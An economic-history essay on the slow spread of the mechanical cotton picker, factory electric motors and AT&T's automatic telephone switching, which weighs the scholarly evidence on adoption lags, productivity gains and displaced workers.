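Inventors had worked on the picker for almost a century. It had to pick the ripe cotton, leave the unripe bolls for a later pass, and avoid collecting too many leaves. Angus Campbell of Chicago built one in 1889 and spent 20 years taking improved versions south for testing. Invention & Technology's *The Machine That Killed King Cotton* quotes one observer as saying, "Why, that cotton ain't clean enough for a dog to lie on." Later machines pulled the cotton out with rotating spindles, but sap, dirt and fibre clogged the spindles, and operators had to clean them with pocket knives.

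John Rust, a Texan who had picked cotton as a boy, and his brother Mack had a more promising machine by 1935. Rust publicly demonstrated it at Stoneville, Mississippi, in 1936. According to Cotton Grower's *Out of Necessity Comes Invention*, a Jackson newspaper called for it to be sunk in the Mississippi River. People expected a revolution in cotton farming, but it did not come for more than ten years.

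Economists disagree about whether the machine or the price of labour delayed adoption. Peterson and Kislev (1981), in *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect*, argue that hand picking was cheaper before the war, and that farmers would have bought the early machines if wages had already reached their post-war level. They rely on a dissertation by Frank Maier, who found the basic design unchanged since the late 1930s. Grove and Heinicke (2003), in *Better Opportunities or Worse?*, reply that engineers had changed the design substantially by 1942 and kept adapting it to local conditions. The first view puts the capability date at about 1936, and the second puts it at least six years later. An unchanged basic design is weak evidence for the earlier date, since tractors had also become much more useful without a change in their basic design.

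The war caused a further delay, because in 1943 the War Production Board refused to let International Harvester build a picker factory. The company's experimental machines picked the whole crop of the Hopson plantation in Mississippi from 1944, and commercial production began in April 1948. The successful design mounted a one-row picker on the back of a Farmall tractor, which the driver drove down the rows in reverse.

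Use then grew quickly. Heinicke and Grove's *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over* (2008) puts the US 10–90 lag at 16 years, about half that of the tractor. The table combines its dates with figures from Grove and Heinicke, Peterson and Kislev, and an International Harvester manager quoted in Invention & Technology's *Farmall Tractor*.

| Year | Share of American cotton harvested by machine (%) |
|---|---|
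| 1946 | almost 0 |
| 1949 | 6 |
| 1951 | 10 |
| 1964 | 78 |
| about 1967 | 90 |
| 1969 | 96 |
| 1972 | 100 |

The change was faster still within each region. The national lag is longer because the regions started at different times:

| Region | Year machines passed 10 percent | 10–90 lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| West | 1951 | 11 |
| Delta states | 1953 | 14 |
| Southeast | 1960 | 9 |

Heinicke and Grove use these dates to argue that Southern customs did little to hold back the picker once it was on sale. The Delta started only two years after the West, while the Southeast, which had similar institutions to the Delta, started seven years after it. The argument is weaker if the start is defined as the year machines picked 20 percent of the crop, because both gaps are then about four years. Costs are stronger evidence for the argument. In 1949 machine picking in the West cost 6.9 cents per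 pound of cotton fibre, against 13.1 cents by hand. In the Southeast machine picking cost slightly more than hand picking, and it did not become reliably cheaper until about 1961.

### The bottleneck moves to weeding

Costs explain the Delta's timing less well. Machine picking was cheaper there in 1949, at 9.4 cents against 11.8 for hand picking, but Delta planters took until the late 1960s to finish the change. Some kept workers on out of a sense of obligation and let their numbers fall as people left. Grove and Heinicke think a more important reason was that hand labour was the best way to thin and weed the crop until the late 1950s, so a planter who bought a picker still needed many workers earlier in the year. Western growers had fewer weeds and did not face this constraint.

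The picker therefore needed a set of other changes before it could replace most of the labour:

- Herbicides applied at planting held back weeds for up to a month, and others killed the weeds that came up later.
- Defoliants stripped the leaves before harvest, much as a killing frost would, so that less leaf ended up in the cotton.
- Gins, the machines that separate fibre from seed, needed new equipment, because machine-picked cotton was wetter and dirtier.
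- Plant breeders and agronomists adapted the cotton plant and the way farmers grew it to suit the machine.

Higher yields also lowered the cost per pound of machine picking, because a picker covers an acre at much the same cost whether the crop is heavy or light. If a pass costs $30 an acre, picking costs 10 cents a pound on a 300-pound crop and 6 cents on a 500-pound one. Fertiliser, better seed and the retirement of poor land raised average American yields from 273 pounds an acre in the late 1940s to 475 in the early 1960s.

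Much of this was public research. In 1946 Congress funded a project to adapt every stage of cotton growing to the harvesting machine, and state experiment stations tested the results locally. Growers in the Southeast started late and could adopt methods that others had already worked out, which probably helps explain why they finished mechanising in nine years.

Forecasters first overestimated how quickly the mechanical picker would spread, then underestimated it. The excitement of 1935 was followed by a stall. In 1947, International Harvester estimated that it could sell 7,113 pickers in total, but by 1963 it had sold more than 24,000. Government experts expected machines to harvest 10 percent of the Arkansas crop in 1955, but they harvested 25 percent. Substitution can stall for years on one task and then finish quickly, so a stall is poor evidence about the pace afterwards. It would have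 been more useful to ask which tasks still needed hand labour, and how close anyone was to doing them more cheaply by machine.

### Did machines push workers out, or did wages pull them away?

Millions of people, many of them Black Southerners, left cotton work after the Second World War. Machines could have pushed them out by reducing the demand for pickers, or better-paid jobs elsewhere could have drawn them away and left farmers to replace them with machines. Either way, there would be fewer pickers and more machines, but the wage for picking should have fallen if machines pushed workers out and risen if better jobs drew them away.

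In *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect*, Peterson and Kislev (1986) estimated the supply of and demand for hand pickers simultaneously. They attributed 79 percent of the decline in hand picking to higher wages outside farming and 21 percent to cheaper machine harvesting. In their 1981 version, which covered only 1949 to 1964, they had attributed the entire decline to higher wages outside farming.

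Grove and Heinicke studied the same 12 states from 1949 to 1964 and reached nearly the opposite result. They rebuilt the data on hand-picking costs to include housing, transport and recruitment, and replaced average factory pay with an estimate of what a farm worker could expect to earn. In their preferred estimates, cheaper machine picking explains about half or more of the decline. Non-farm wages explain at most 26 percent in any of their estimates. Falling cotton prices also contributed, as did the Soil Bank, a federal programme that paid growers to take land out of cotton.

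The two sets of percentages measure different things. Peterson and Kislev divided the decline between two causes, while Grove and Heinicke measured each cause against the whole decline and counted rising yields as an opposing effect. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from one modelling choice. When Grove and Heinicke let yields affect the supply of pickers but not farmers' demand for them, as Peterson and Kislev had in 1986, the pull again came out at nearly three times the push. That choice is hard to defend because a heavier crop needs more picking.

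Pay data don't clearly show whether demand for cotton pickers fell. The real rate per pound picked fell by 31 percent between 1949 and 1964, which Grove and Heinicke take as a sign of falling demand. But Peterson and Kislev had already argued in 1981 that pickers could gather more cotton in an hour as yields rose, and that real hourly farm wages in the cotton states went up. Those wages were for hired farm workers in general, so they don't establish what pickers earned.

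Peterson and Kislev's 1986 data have a more serious problem, because their series begins in 1930 and they had to construct the cost of machine picking for years when nobody could buy a commercial picker. In some versions of Grove and Heinicke's estimates, higher non-farm wages appear to increase hand picking slightly, which makes little sense and probably means that the model cannot separate the effect of wages from that of yields.

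The push seems to have been stronger after 1949, but the pull probably was during the war, when real pay for picking more than doubled and planters had good reason to want a machine. Grove and Heinicke accept that Peterson and Kislev's result may fit those earlier years better. If so, scarce labour helped bring the picker to market, and the picker then made labour plentiful again.

The job losses came late. Until 1953, Western growers used machines to pick additional cotton and displaced few workers. In the South, Heinicke and Grove date most of the displacement to after 1959, more than ten years after commercial production began and over twenty after Rust's demonstration at Stoneville. Federal and state governments had spent heavily to help growers mechanise but gave the displaced pickers almost no help finding other work.

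## Electric motors in American factories, 1880s to 1929

American manufacturers began using electric motors in about 1883, but large gains appeared in national productivity figures only in the 1920s. Unlike cotton growers, who had to wait for a machine that could do the last hand task, factory owners had a usable motor early on. But most of its value came from rebuilding the factory around it, and few owners did so before the First World War. The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990), which he wrote to explain why computers had not yet raised measured productivity. Later studies support much of his account of how the gains arose, but they suggest that individual factories got them sooner than the national figures imply.

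### One engine for the whole building

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine usually drove every machine. It turned iron or steel shafts, typically three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected these line shafts to shorter countershafts, and the countershafts to the machines. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if that meant moving the work back and forth between them. Belts reached the upper floors through holes in the ceilings, which could also let fire spread. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) reconstructs this system from engineers' reports of the time.

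The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were running. Engineers estimated that turning them took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. A large plant often had thousands of feet of shafting and belts, with thousands of drip oilers. Operators filled and adjusted the oilers every day and shortened belts that had stretched. If a shaft or the engine broke down, a whole room of machines stopped, and sometimes the whole factory.

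### From line shafts to a motor on each machine

Owners first used motors only to replace engines. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, an engineering professor visiting in 1895 found the motors in the basement, near the engines they had replaced. One drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts, using current from a dam upriver. This was a tool-level change because nothing on the factory floor was different.

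Whether switching to electric motors saved money depended on the size of the factory. *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, by Devine, cites 1891 figures showing that small steam engines burned 7 to 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, while large ones burned as little as 1.5. Electric motors were about equally efficient at any size, so a small printing shop could save money by switching, but a big mill usually could not unless it had cheap water power within reach. In 1889, printers and publishers owned more than a quarter of the motor capacity in manufacturing.

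In the 1890s some manufacturers began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft, an arrangement called group drive. General Electric's plant at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning 5,260 feet of shafting, about 120 feet each. With group drive, one department could stop while the others kept running, and buildings could take new shapes. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building. Machines in those wings would have been very awkward to drive by belt from a central shaft.

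Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of a finished product, so even a 25 percent saving on fuel reduced the total cost by less than 1 percent. Fuel savings alone would have given factories little reason to switch to electricity.

Unit drive gave each machine its own motor and did away with the shafts. A few manufacturers were using it before 1900, but most engineers advised against it for any but the largest machines because of the cost of the motors. The machines in a group seldom all worked hard at once, so a group motor had to carry only their average load plus a margin, while a motor on a single machine had to meet that machine's peak load. Unit drive therefore often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, and it usually cost somewhat more to install.

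### What factories gained from losing the shafts

Without shafts, owners could arrange machines in the order the work passed through them. Materials travelled shorter distances and doubled back less. Owners could also move a machine without disturbing its neighbours, and use floor space that the shafts had never reached. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor area.

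With the overhead belts gone, travelling cranes could also cross any part of the factory. This mattered because workers often spent longer getting a heavy piece into and out of a machine than the machine spent cutting it. Factories put lights and skylights where the belts had been, and the air carried less grease and dust.

Owners could choose a light, single-storey building because its walls and roof no longer had to support heavy shafting (David and Wright, 2003, *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*). A faulty motor stopped only one machine, and owners could alter or extend one department while the rest of the plant kept working. According to a case study that Devine cites, the Scovill Manufacturing Company in Connecticut chose unit drive mainly because it made the plant easier to expand.

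These benefits were worth much more than the savings in power. Driving the machinery accounted for less than a tenth of production costs, and probably closer to a twentieth, so even free power would have cut costs by only about 5 percent. In 1901 Francis Crocker, an engineering professor, reported that factories often got 20 or 30 percent more output after electrifying, with the same floor space, machines and workers. A 20 percent rise cuts the labour and building cost of each item by about 17 percent. His evidence came from manufacturers who had chosen electricity and were describing their success at engineers' meetings, so it probably overstates the typical gain. But the gains in output explain why the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

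### How fast motors replaced steam

Devine's horsepower figures cover machinery that manufacturers drove with motors or directly with engines. The total used in the last column also includes water wheels and other sources.

| Year | Steam engines driving machinery (million hp) | Electric motors (million hp) | Electric share of drive capacity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 4.6 | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| 1899 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 4.8 |
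| 1909 | 12.0 | 4.6 | 24.7 |
| 1919 | 11.5 | 15.6 | 53.1 |
| 1929 | 6.9 | 33.8 | 78.4 |
| 1939 | 4.2 | 44.8 | 86.1 |

Steam capacity grew by half between 1899 and 1909, even as electricity's share rose fivefold. From 1909 to 1919 motors accounted for all the net growth in capacity, yet manufacturers gave up only about 4 percent of their steam engines, compared with 40 percent in the 1920s. Like farmers replacing horses with tractors, manufacturers had switched their new purchases well before the old stock disappeared.

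Electric motors never fully replaced other sources of factory power; their share was 86 percent in 1939 and about the same in the early 1980s. Taking 86 percent as the ceiling, motors went from 10 to 90 percent of it between about 1902 and 1929. This 27-year lag was slightly shorter than the tractor's.

The figures for the 1920s may overstate electricity's share of factory power, because a factory that switched from group to unit drive bought several times as much motor capacity to do the same work. If half of the motor capacity in 1929 was needed only at peaks, electricity's share of the power in ordinary use was closer to 65 percent than 78.

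Horsepower also doesn't show how many factories had reorganised. In 1909, electric motors provided a quarter of drive capacity, but most factories that had motors still used them to turn shafts. Nobody collected comprehensive figures on unit drive, so Devine inferred its spread from indirect evidence, concluding that it became the most common method during the late 1910s and the 1920s. Engineers still disagreed in 1926 about how common it was. One from General Electric judged that it seemed to predominate, but only among newly installed equipment.

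### The productivity jump of the 1920s

The index numbers in Devine's article show how output and inputs changed as growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity (TFP) jumped from under 1 percent a year to over 5 percent:

| Change over the decade | 1909–1919 | 1919–1929 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | +41% | +64% |
| Hours worked | +25% | −5% |
| Capital | +71% | +8% |

If labour receives two thirds of income and capital one third, these changes imply TFP growth of about 0.1 percent a year in the 1910s and 5 percent a year in the 1920s. The most striking difference is that manufacturers added capital much faster than output in the 1910s, but produced far more in the 1920s with only slightly more capital. David and Wright, in *Early Twentieth Century Productivity Growth Dynamics*, identify this reversal in output per unit of capital as the proximate source of the surge in TFP growth.

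Electrification can help explain productivity in both decades. Under group drive, owners often added motors to a plant and left the old engines and shafting in place. David argued that this raised the amount of capital per unit of output and held down measured productivity. When firms later built factories without shafts, they no longer had to maintain two systems. Part of the productivity leap in the 1920s may therefore have been a recovery from the period when factories kept both.

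The war made the 1910s an unusual baseline, but it does not account for the faster productivity growth of the 1920s, which also far exceeded the prewar rate. Output per hour in manufacturing grew at a trend rate of 1.5 percent a year from 1899 to 1914 and by 5.1 percent a year from 1919 to 1929.

TFP growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups in the 1920s. The exception was transport equipment, which had already grown exceptionally fast in the 1910s. David and Wright borrow the economist Arnold Harberger's distinction between "yeast" growth, which raises productivity everywhere together, and "mushroom" growth, which appears in scattered places. The 1920s clearly fit the yeast pattern. Electrification would be expected to produce such a broad surge, but an economy-wide rise in wages could also have affected nearly every industry.

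David tried to measure how much electricity contributed by comparing industries. TFP growth accelerated more in industries that had added more "secondary" motors, which he and Wright treat as a proxy for unit drive. He calculated that growth in the use of these motors could account statistically for about half of the 5-percentage-point acceleration in manufacturing TFP growth. The other half would then have other sources, such as continuous-process methods or more shift work.

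This estimate is the best-known number in the literature, but it is fairly unreliable. An industry with booming demand would build new factories, fit them with motors and run them closer to capacity, so its productivity could rise for reasons other than the motors. The proxy is also doubtful, because secondary motors are usually defined as those running on current that a factory generated itself. If David's figures follow that definition, they leave out plants that adopted unit drive and bought all their power. The figure of one half is better read as a rough sign that electricity mattered a great deal than as a measurement of its effect.

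### Why owners waited

David's main explanation is that replacing an old factory that still worked was usually not worthwhile. Suppose an old factory's running costs are $9 per item. A new electric factory would cost $9.50 per item, with $7.50 in running costs and $2 for the building and equipment, so the owner keeps the old one. But an owner who needs a new factory anyway chooses electricity, because a new steam factory would cost $11 per item. This explanation fits the fact that the best electric factories first appeared in industries with fast-growing demand, such as tobacco, fabricated metals and transport equipment. Elsewhere, owners mostly waited for their buildings to wear out.

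Power was also dear, or simply not on sale. In 1909, 64 percent of the motor capacity in manufacturing ran on current that factories generated themselves, so many owners who wanted motors also had to buy an engine and a generator. Ten years later utilities supplied 57 percent. Several changes had made their power cheaper:

- Alternating current allowed them to send power over long distances, and so to build fewer and larger power stations.
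- Steam turbines cost less than steam engines, and the saving grew with size.
- Companies such as Commonwealth Edison bought up small utilities and combined their customers into one market.
- State regulation replaced town and city regulation in many places, which made it easier to finance regional networks.

According to David and Wright, electrification gained momentum only after 1914 to 1917, when utilities' inflation-adjusted rates fell substantially. Even then, firms that already owned generators were reluctant to abandon them. Utilities more easily won customers among new factories and small manufacturers, many of which had been renting shaft power along with their floor space.

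Engineers also still had much of the design work to do. The alternating-current motor, on sale from 1892, was smaller, simpler and cheaper than the direct-current motor, but its speed could not vary much without harming its performance. This was a serious drawback for general-purpose machine tools, but it mattered less as manufacturers moved to specialised machines that ran at nearly constant speeds. Toolmakers were also slow to adapt. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had modified 30 percent of their models for unit drive, and a 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as a trend.

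People also had to learn how to lay out electric factories for many kinds of product and in many places. David thought this required "a cadre of experienced factory architects and electrical engineers" (quoted in Pethokoukis, 2023, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*). They learned mainly by building factories, so they could learn only as fast as manufacturers ordered new ones. Construction firms had little reason to pay for this learning, because their staff often moved to competitors and took what they knew with them.

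Ignorance of electricity's potential was a much smaller obstacle. By 1904 most observers already expected unit drive to take over for nearly all large tools, and some expected the same for small ones. Their forecast took roughly two decades to come true.

These causes overlap, and no study has measured how much of the delay each one caused. Cheap power would have had less effect if manufacturers had had no reason to build, and the building boom of the 1920s would have produced fewer electric factories if power had still been expensive. The date when electric drive was ready for use depends on what the motor was supposed to do. A motor could turn a shaft by 1885, but an ordinary manufacturer could not buy the affordable current, suitable machines and competent design needed for a whole unit-drive factory until the late 1910s.

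### Scarce labour and the comparison with Britain and Japan

David and Wright think that electrification alone cannot explain the 1920s. In the decade before 1914, more than a million European immigrants a year came to the United States. The war stopped most of this immigration, and Congress then restricted it by law. After 1920, the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to prices in general, was 50 to 70 percent higher than ten years earlier. Workers changed jobs less often, and employers hired more selectively.

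In the 1920s, the industries where labour productivity rose most also tended to be those where capital productivity, or output per unit of capital, rose most. Higher wages gave firms a reason to use less labour, but replacing workers with machines would not by itself have produced this pattern, because it would have raised labour productivity and lowered capital productivity.

David and Wright argue that electrification and expensive labour reinforced each other. Materials moved faster, so workers spent less time waiting. Stoppages were expensive in a tightly connected plant, so firms gained more from steady, reliable employees. Individual control of machines also gave workers more room to specialise and use their judgement. High investment in the 1920s then let firms change their buildings and employment practices together. The argument is plausible, though scatter plots of a few dozen industries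 can't show how much each effect contributed.

Other countries offer a partial check, since they adopted the same motors under different conditions. David and Wright collected these growth rates for manufacturing TFP:

| Country | Before the rise (% a year) | During it | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.2 (1909–19) | 5.3 (1919–29) | just under 2 (1929–37) |
| Japan | 2.2 (1908–20) | 4.3 (1920–30) | 2.2 (1930–38) |
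| Britain | 0.6 (1873–1913) | 1.9 (1924–37) | |

Britain's experience was similar to America's. Capital per unit of output fell in every British manufacturing group between 1924 and 1937, after rising for decades. Parliament set up the Central Electricity Board in 1926, and the country built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933. Productivity grew faster after 1929 than before, which matches the timing of the new power supply.

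The British gain was much smaller, though, and wages are unlikely to be the reason, since real labour costs in manufacturing rose by about 4.5 percent a year in both countries between 1913 and 1924. David and Wright suggest that American managers had more experience with expensive labour, and that American high schools produced recruits who could follow written instructions and adjust to new routines. Britain also had an overvalued currency and shrinking export markets in the 1920s. We cannot tell from this comparison which of these differences mattered.

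In Japan, many small workshops had never used steam because engines were too expensive. They could afford small motors, so they mechanised and electrified at the same time. After the Swedish Match Trust was formed in 1921, Japanese matches lost their foreign markets, and two large new companies tried to dominate the home market. They failed because the many small match factories survived by running German-designed machines on small motors. By 1930 Japan had switched to electric power more completely than the United States. Japanese productivity growth also rose less abruptly, which led David and Wright to suggest that the First World War had delayed factory building in America, creating a backlog for the 1920s. This inference depends on which estimates one trusts, because an older set shows Japanese manufacturing productivity growing more slowly in the 1920s than in the years just before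 and after.

### Later tests of the standard story

David and Wright also used Britain to argue that latecomers can catch up quickly. They wrote that by the end of the 1930s, electric power was about as widespread in British manufacturing as in American. Ristuccia and Solomou (2010), in *General Purpose Technologies and Economic Growth*, dispute this. They measured electricity consumption per manufacturing worker in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and found that American workers used about three times as much as Europeans for most of the interwar period. In the early 1920s, consumption per worker in the other countries was about what it had been in the United States in 1907. By the mid-1930s it had reached the American level of 1920, so they were still some fifteen years behind.

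Both claims could be true. If an American worker had six horsepower of machinery and a British worker two, and all of it was electric, both countries would be fully electrified, but the American would still use three times as much electricity. British manufacturers had good reason to use less, since in 1935 they paid about 50 percent more for electricity than American firms did. Britain may well have caught up in replacing steam but not in the amount of power per worker.

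Ristuccia and Solomou also dispute the broader theory that a general-purpose technology first slows productivity growth and later speeds it up. They argue that several such technologies are always at different stages at once, so historians cannot infer the effect of any one of them from the national growth rate. American growth had also long moved in irregular swings of around twenty years, and part of the 1920s boom may have been another upswing. The objection is strong against any account that credits the whole jump to electricity, but weaker against David and Wright, who never claimed that and who list Ford's assembly methods and new chemical processes among the decade's other changes.

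*Powering Up Productivity*, by Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), challenges the idea of a long delay more directly. It follows industries within American counties from 1890 to 1940. Some industries had needed a lot of power since before electrification was widespread, and some counties were close to early hydroelectric plants. If electricity raised productivity, being near one of these plants should have helped power-intensive industries the most. Fiszbein and colleagues found that electricity raised output per worker and that the gains were "rapid and long-lasting". Cheaper energy explains only part of the effect. Firms also seem to have reorganised production fairly quickly and invested in more capital per worker.

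This is better evidence of cause than David's comparison of industries, because a firm's recent success could not determine where rivers were suitable for dams. But it does not directly test the 1920s surge, because more capital per worker raises output per worker even if TFP stays the same, and counties near cheap hydroelectric power were the most favourable places to electrify. The finding is also compatible with a long delay in the national figures, since factories may have gained soon after they got cheap power, but most may have had to wait until the late 1910s to get it.

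Evidence from individual factories also suggests that the gains from electrification began before the 1920s. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) studied manufacturers in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926 and found that those that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that did not. Better-run firms may have electrified sooner, which would exaggerate the estimated effect.

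Electrification's effect on jobs varied. Damron found that it raised average wages but had mixed effects on workers overall. Fiszbein and colleagues found that employment grew along with output where firms had initially been small, but that productivity rose without much growth in employment where firms had been large. Total hours worked in manufacturing rose in every decade from 1879 until the 1920s, when they fell slightly despite the boom in output.

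Later studies support David's explanation of where the gains came from, since they also find that electricity did more than make power cheaper. The evidence that firms needed decades to learn how to use it is weaker. The productivity surge came almost forty years after the first factory motor, but less than ten years after utility rates fell between 1914 and 1917, and the First World War took up much of that time.

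## Telephone operators and automatic switching, 1892 to 1978

AT&T owned most of the American telephone network, yet it took almost sixty years to replace its local operators with machines. It owned about two dozen regional telephone companies, known together as the Bell System, and the company that made their equipment. It had plenty of capital and had been testing automatic switching since the early 1900s. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, study AT&T partly because these advantages rule out several common explanations of slow diffusion, such as lacking credit or not knowing what other firms know. They argue that some of the delay was internal, because the way AT&T connected calls affected almost everything else it did.

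Operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1889, Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a machine to do this, supposedly because the local operator was married to a competitor and was redirecting Strowger's calls. In later versions the caller turned a dial, which sent electrical pulses down the line. The pulses moved a series of selectors at the exchange until the circuit was complete.

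| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1889 | Strowger invents automatic switching |
| 1892 | The first public automatic exchange opens in La Porte, Indiana |
| 1917 | AT&T's engineers recommend automatic switching for large cities |
| November 1919 | The Bell System installs its first dial telephones, in Norfolk, Virginia |
| 1930 | 32 percent of Bell telephones have dial service |
| 1940 | 60 percent of Bell telephones have dial service |
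| June 1978 | The last manual Bell exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, changes to dial |

The lag is 89 years if measured from the invention to the last exchange, 59 years from the first Bell installation to the last, and 21 years from the first installation to a 60 percent share. The lag from 10 to 90 percent was probably 30 to 35 years, about the same as the tractor's, though this is a rough estimate. Bell passed 10 percent sometime in the 1920s. At the pace of the 1930s it would have reached 90 percent in about 1951, but wartime limits on copper stopped new installations for several years, which probably pushed the date to the mid-1950s. In 1940 a witness told Congress that telephone service would be completely mechanised within a few years, but this took until 1978.

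### When automatic exchanges were good enough

A few independent telephone companies adopted Strowger's system long before Bell did. Many used it in small rural exchanges, where it was hard to provide an operator around the clock.

A few dozen of AT&T's Bell exchanges bought a small automatic system in the early 1900s, and AT&T tried a larger one in 1903, but neither worked well enough to justify its use. Manual switching had also improved, and by 1905 it was fast and reliable in exchanges of nearly every size. Automatic equipment took about another decade to match its speed and accuracy. In 1917 AT&T's engineers began recommending automatic equipment for local calls in large cities with several exchanges, where they expected it to reduce the number of operators by 70 to 80 percent.

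Automatic switching was therefore good enough in the 1890s for a village that wanted night service, but perhaps not until 1917 for a large city. The later date rests mainly on AT&T's internal history of the technology. Independent telephone companies had automatic exchanges in Chicago, Dayton and Grand Rapids by 1904, so the equipment may have been usable in cities earlier than AT&T thought.

### What else had to change

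In a large city, one operator usually answered the caller and passed the call to a second, who rang the other telephone. The first operator also timed the call and wrote the ticket for the bill. Other operators looked up numbers, dealt with faults and wrong numbers, or set up long-distance calls. A company that replaced the switchboard also had to change much else:

- **Telephones and directories.** Every customer needed a telephone with a dial and a new directory.
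- **Numbers.** Callers in large cities had asked for an exchange by name, followed by four digits. AT&T put letters on the dial so that they could dial the start of the name.
- **Customers' habits.** Companies taught people to dial through newspapers, cinema announcements and demonstrations. Some customers resented having to do it themselves.
- **Exchanges.** Engineers rewired each exchange and sometimes put up a new building. They also needed special switchboards to connect dial exchanges with manual ones.
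- **Accounts.** Equipment costs replaced wages, and regulators had to approve any change in prices.

Preparing an exchange typically took two to three years, but the cutover, when workers disconnected the manual switchboard and connected the automatic equipment, took a few minutes.

Making automatic switching fit with the rest of the business was harder for telephone companies than reassigning operators' other tasks. Feigenbaum and Gross reject the simpler explanation that operators' jobs combined too many tasks for one machine to take over, because companies could hand billing and call monitoring to other workers fairly easily.

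Their model shows how this can block a useful machine. Each activity, such as billing, depends on its own task and on one shared task, switching. Automating either task saves an amount s, and there is a further benefit, m, if both use the same method:

unit cost = 1 − s × (number of tasks automated) − m (if the methods match)

If s is 0.10 and m is 0.15, the cost is 0.85 when both tasks are manual, 0.90 when only switching is automatic, and 0.65 when both are automatic. Automating switching alone makes the firm worse off, even though the machine is cheaper than an operator. Automating everything is best, unless the equipment for all the activities costs too much.

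Consistent with this account, telephone companies employed fewer operators but more clerks, electrical engineers and managers after a cutover. But Feigenbaum and Gross do not estimate the benefit of using methods that match, so the model cannot be used to calculate how many years interdependence added to the delay. Bell installed its first dial telephones only two years after its engineers recommended them, which suggests that inadequate equipment caused much of the delay before 1919. This cause overlaps with interdependence, though, because part of improving the equipment was making it work with the existing network.

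### Why large cities came first

The number of possible connections in a network grows much faster than the number of subscribers:

possible connections = n(n − 1) / 2

An exchange area with 1,000 subscribers has about 500,000 possible connections, and one with 10,000 has about 50 million. In large cities, operators had to learn more switchboard positions and pass more calls to one another. Feigenbaum and Gross assume the cost of manual switching rises in proportion to possible connections, so a city with ten times as many subscribers would save about a hundred times as much by automating.

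This probably overstates the advantage of size, because operators handled actual calls, not possible ones. According to the same study, the industry's employees per million calls fell from 15.5 in 1902 to 12.0 in 1917, while the number of telephones rose almost fivefold. If manual switching had become so much more expensive as networks grew, we would expect the number of employees per call to rise. The national average could still hide rising costs in the largest cities.

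Larger cities tended to change over earlier, which is stronger evidence that size mattered. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least some dial service, compared with 79 percent of the next 50, 31 percent of the next 400, and 7 percent of the rest. The large number of small places explains much of why the changeover took so long to finish. More than 40 percent of Americans still lived in rural areas in 1940, and Santa Catalina Island had only about 2,000 people when its exchange finally changed over.

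A shortage of workers seems to have mattered less for AT&T than for Mississippi planters after the 1927 flood. AT&T's managers complained of rising wages and too few qualified operators, and up to 40 percent of operators left each year. Yet cities where more young women already had jobs were no more likely to get dial service. AT&T had also made its shortage worse by hiring mostly young, white, American-born women, and it employed no Black operators until after 1940.

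Each conversion made later ones easier. AT&T could spread the cost of learning over thousands of exchanges, and it developed a standard procedure that local managers could repeat. Growth may also have raised the returns to automation. In *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation* (2022), an earlier draft of the AT&T study, Feigenbaum and Gross argued that residential service grew quickly after a cutover and that larger local networks had more to gain from automation. The abstract of their 2023 revision omits this claim. The populations of the converted cities were already growing faster before the cutovers, so dial service may not have caused the growth. The argument that AT&T learned from earlier conversions is more convincing, though it doesn't show how much cheaper each conversion became.

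### Monopoly and local decisions

AT&T had a reason to invest in labour-saving equipment even though it was a regulated monopoly. Regulators limited its profits to a set return on its capital, so it could use new equipment to justify higher prices. Newspapers often reported a rate increase alongside an exchange's switch to automatic equipment.

Automation also took decades in countries with different regulation. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and in Australia the same change lasted from 1912 to 1991. This is good evidence that American regulation was not the main cause of the slow pace. It is weaker evidence about the effect of competition, because the state ran the telephone service in both countries. Feigenbaum and Gross think competition would probably have slowed automation by leaving each company with fewer customers to share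 the cost. But the first American companies to automate were independents, many of which had entered the industry to compete with Bell.

AT&T was also less centralized than it appears. Its engineers made recommendations, but managers of the regional companies decided when to convert each exchange. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed to dial in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did not change until March 1939. AT&T could still decide things like numbering and telephone design for the whole Bell System. Interdependence could cause longer delays where separate firms have to agree on such things.

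### What happened to the operators

Feigenbaum and Gross (*Answering the Call of Automation*, 2024) used differences in timing like the one between Lawrence and Lowell to study how automatic switching affected workers. They searched more than 26,000 newspaper pages for reports of cutovers and combined the dates with census records from 1910 to 1940. Their main sample has 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, which usually changed over all at once. They compared changes in the 261 cities that changed over before the 1940 census with changes in the others, allowing for city size.

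The researchers traced about 27,000 individual operators from one census to the next. Because women often changed their surnames when they married, the researchers used family trees from the genealogy site FamilySearch to follow them. They then compared the operators with other working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhoods.

Ten years later, operators from cities with a cutover to automatic switching were 8 percentage points less likely to be working as telephone company operators than operators from other cities. Most operators left the job within ten years anyway, which limited the difference. The cutover removed about a third of those who would otherwise have stayed. Few found other work in the telephone industry.

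Older operators lost the most. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to have any job, while the effect on younger women's employment was smaller and less certain. Among women of all ages who were still working, those exposed to a cutover were about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved into a lower-paying occupation. In cities without a cutover, former operators worked in occupations that paid about 8 percent more than those of similar women. In cities with a cutover, this advantage was about two thirds smaller.

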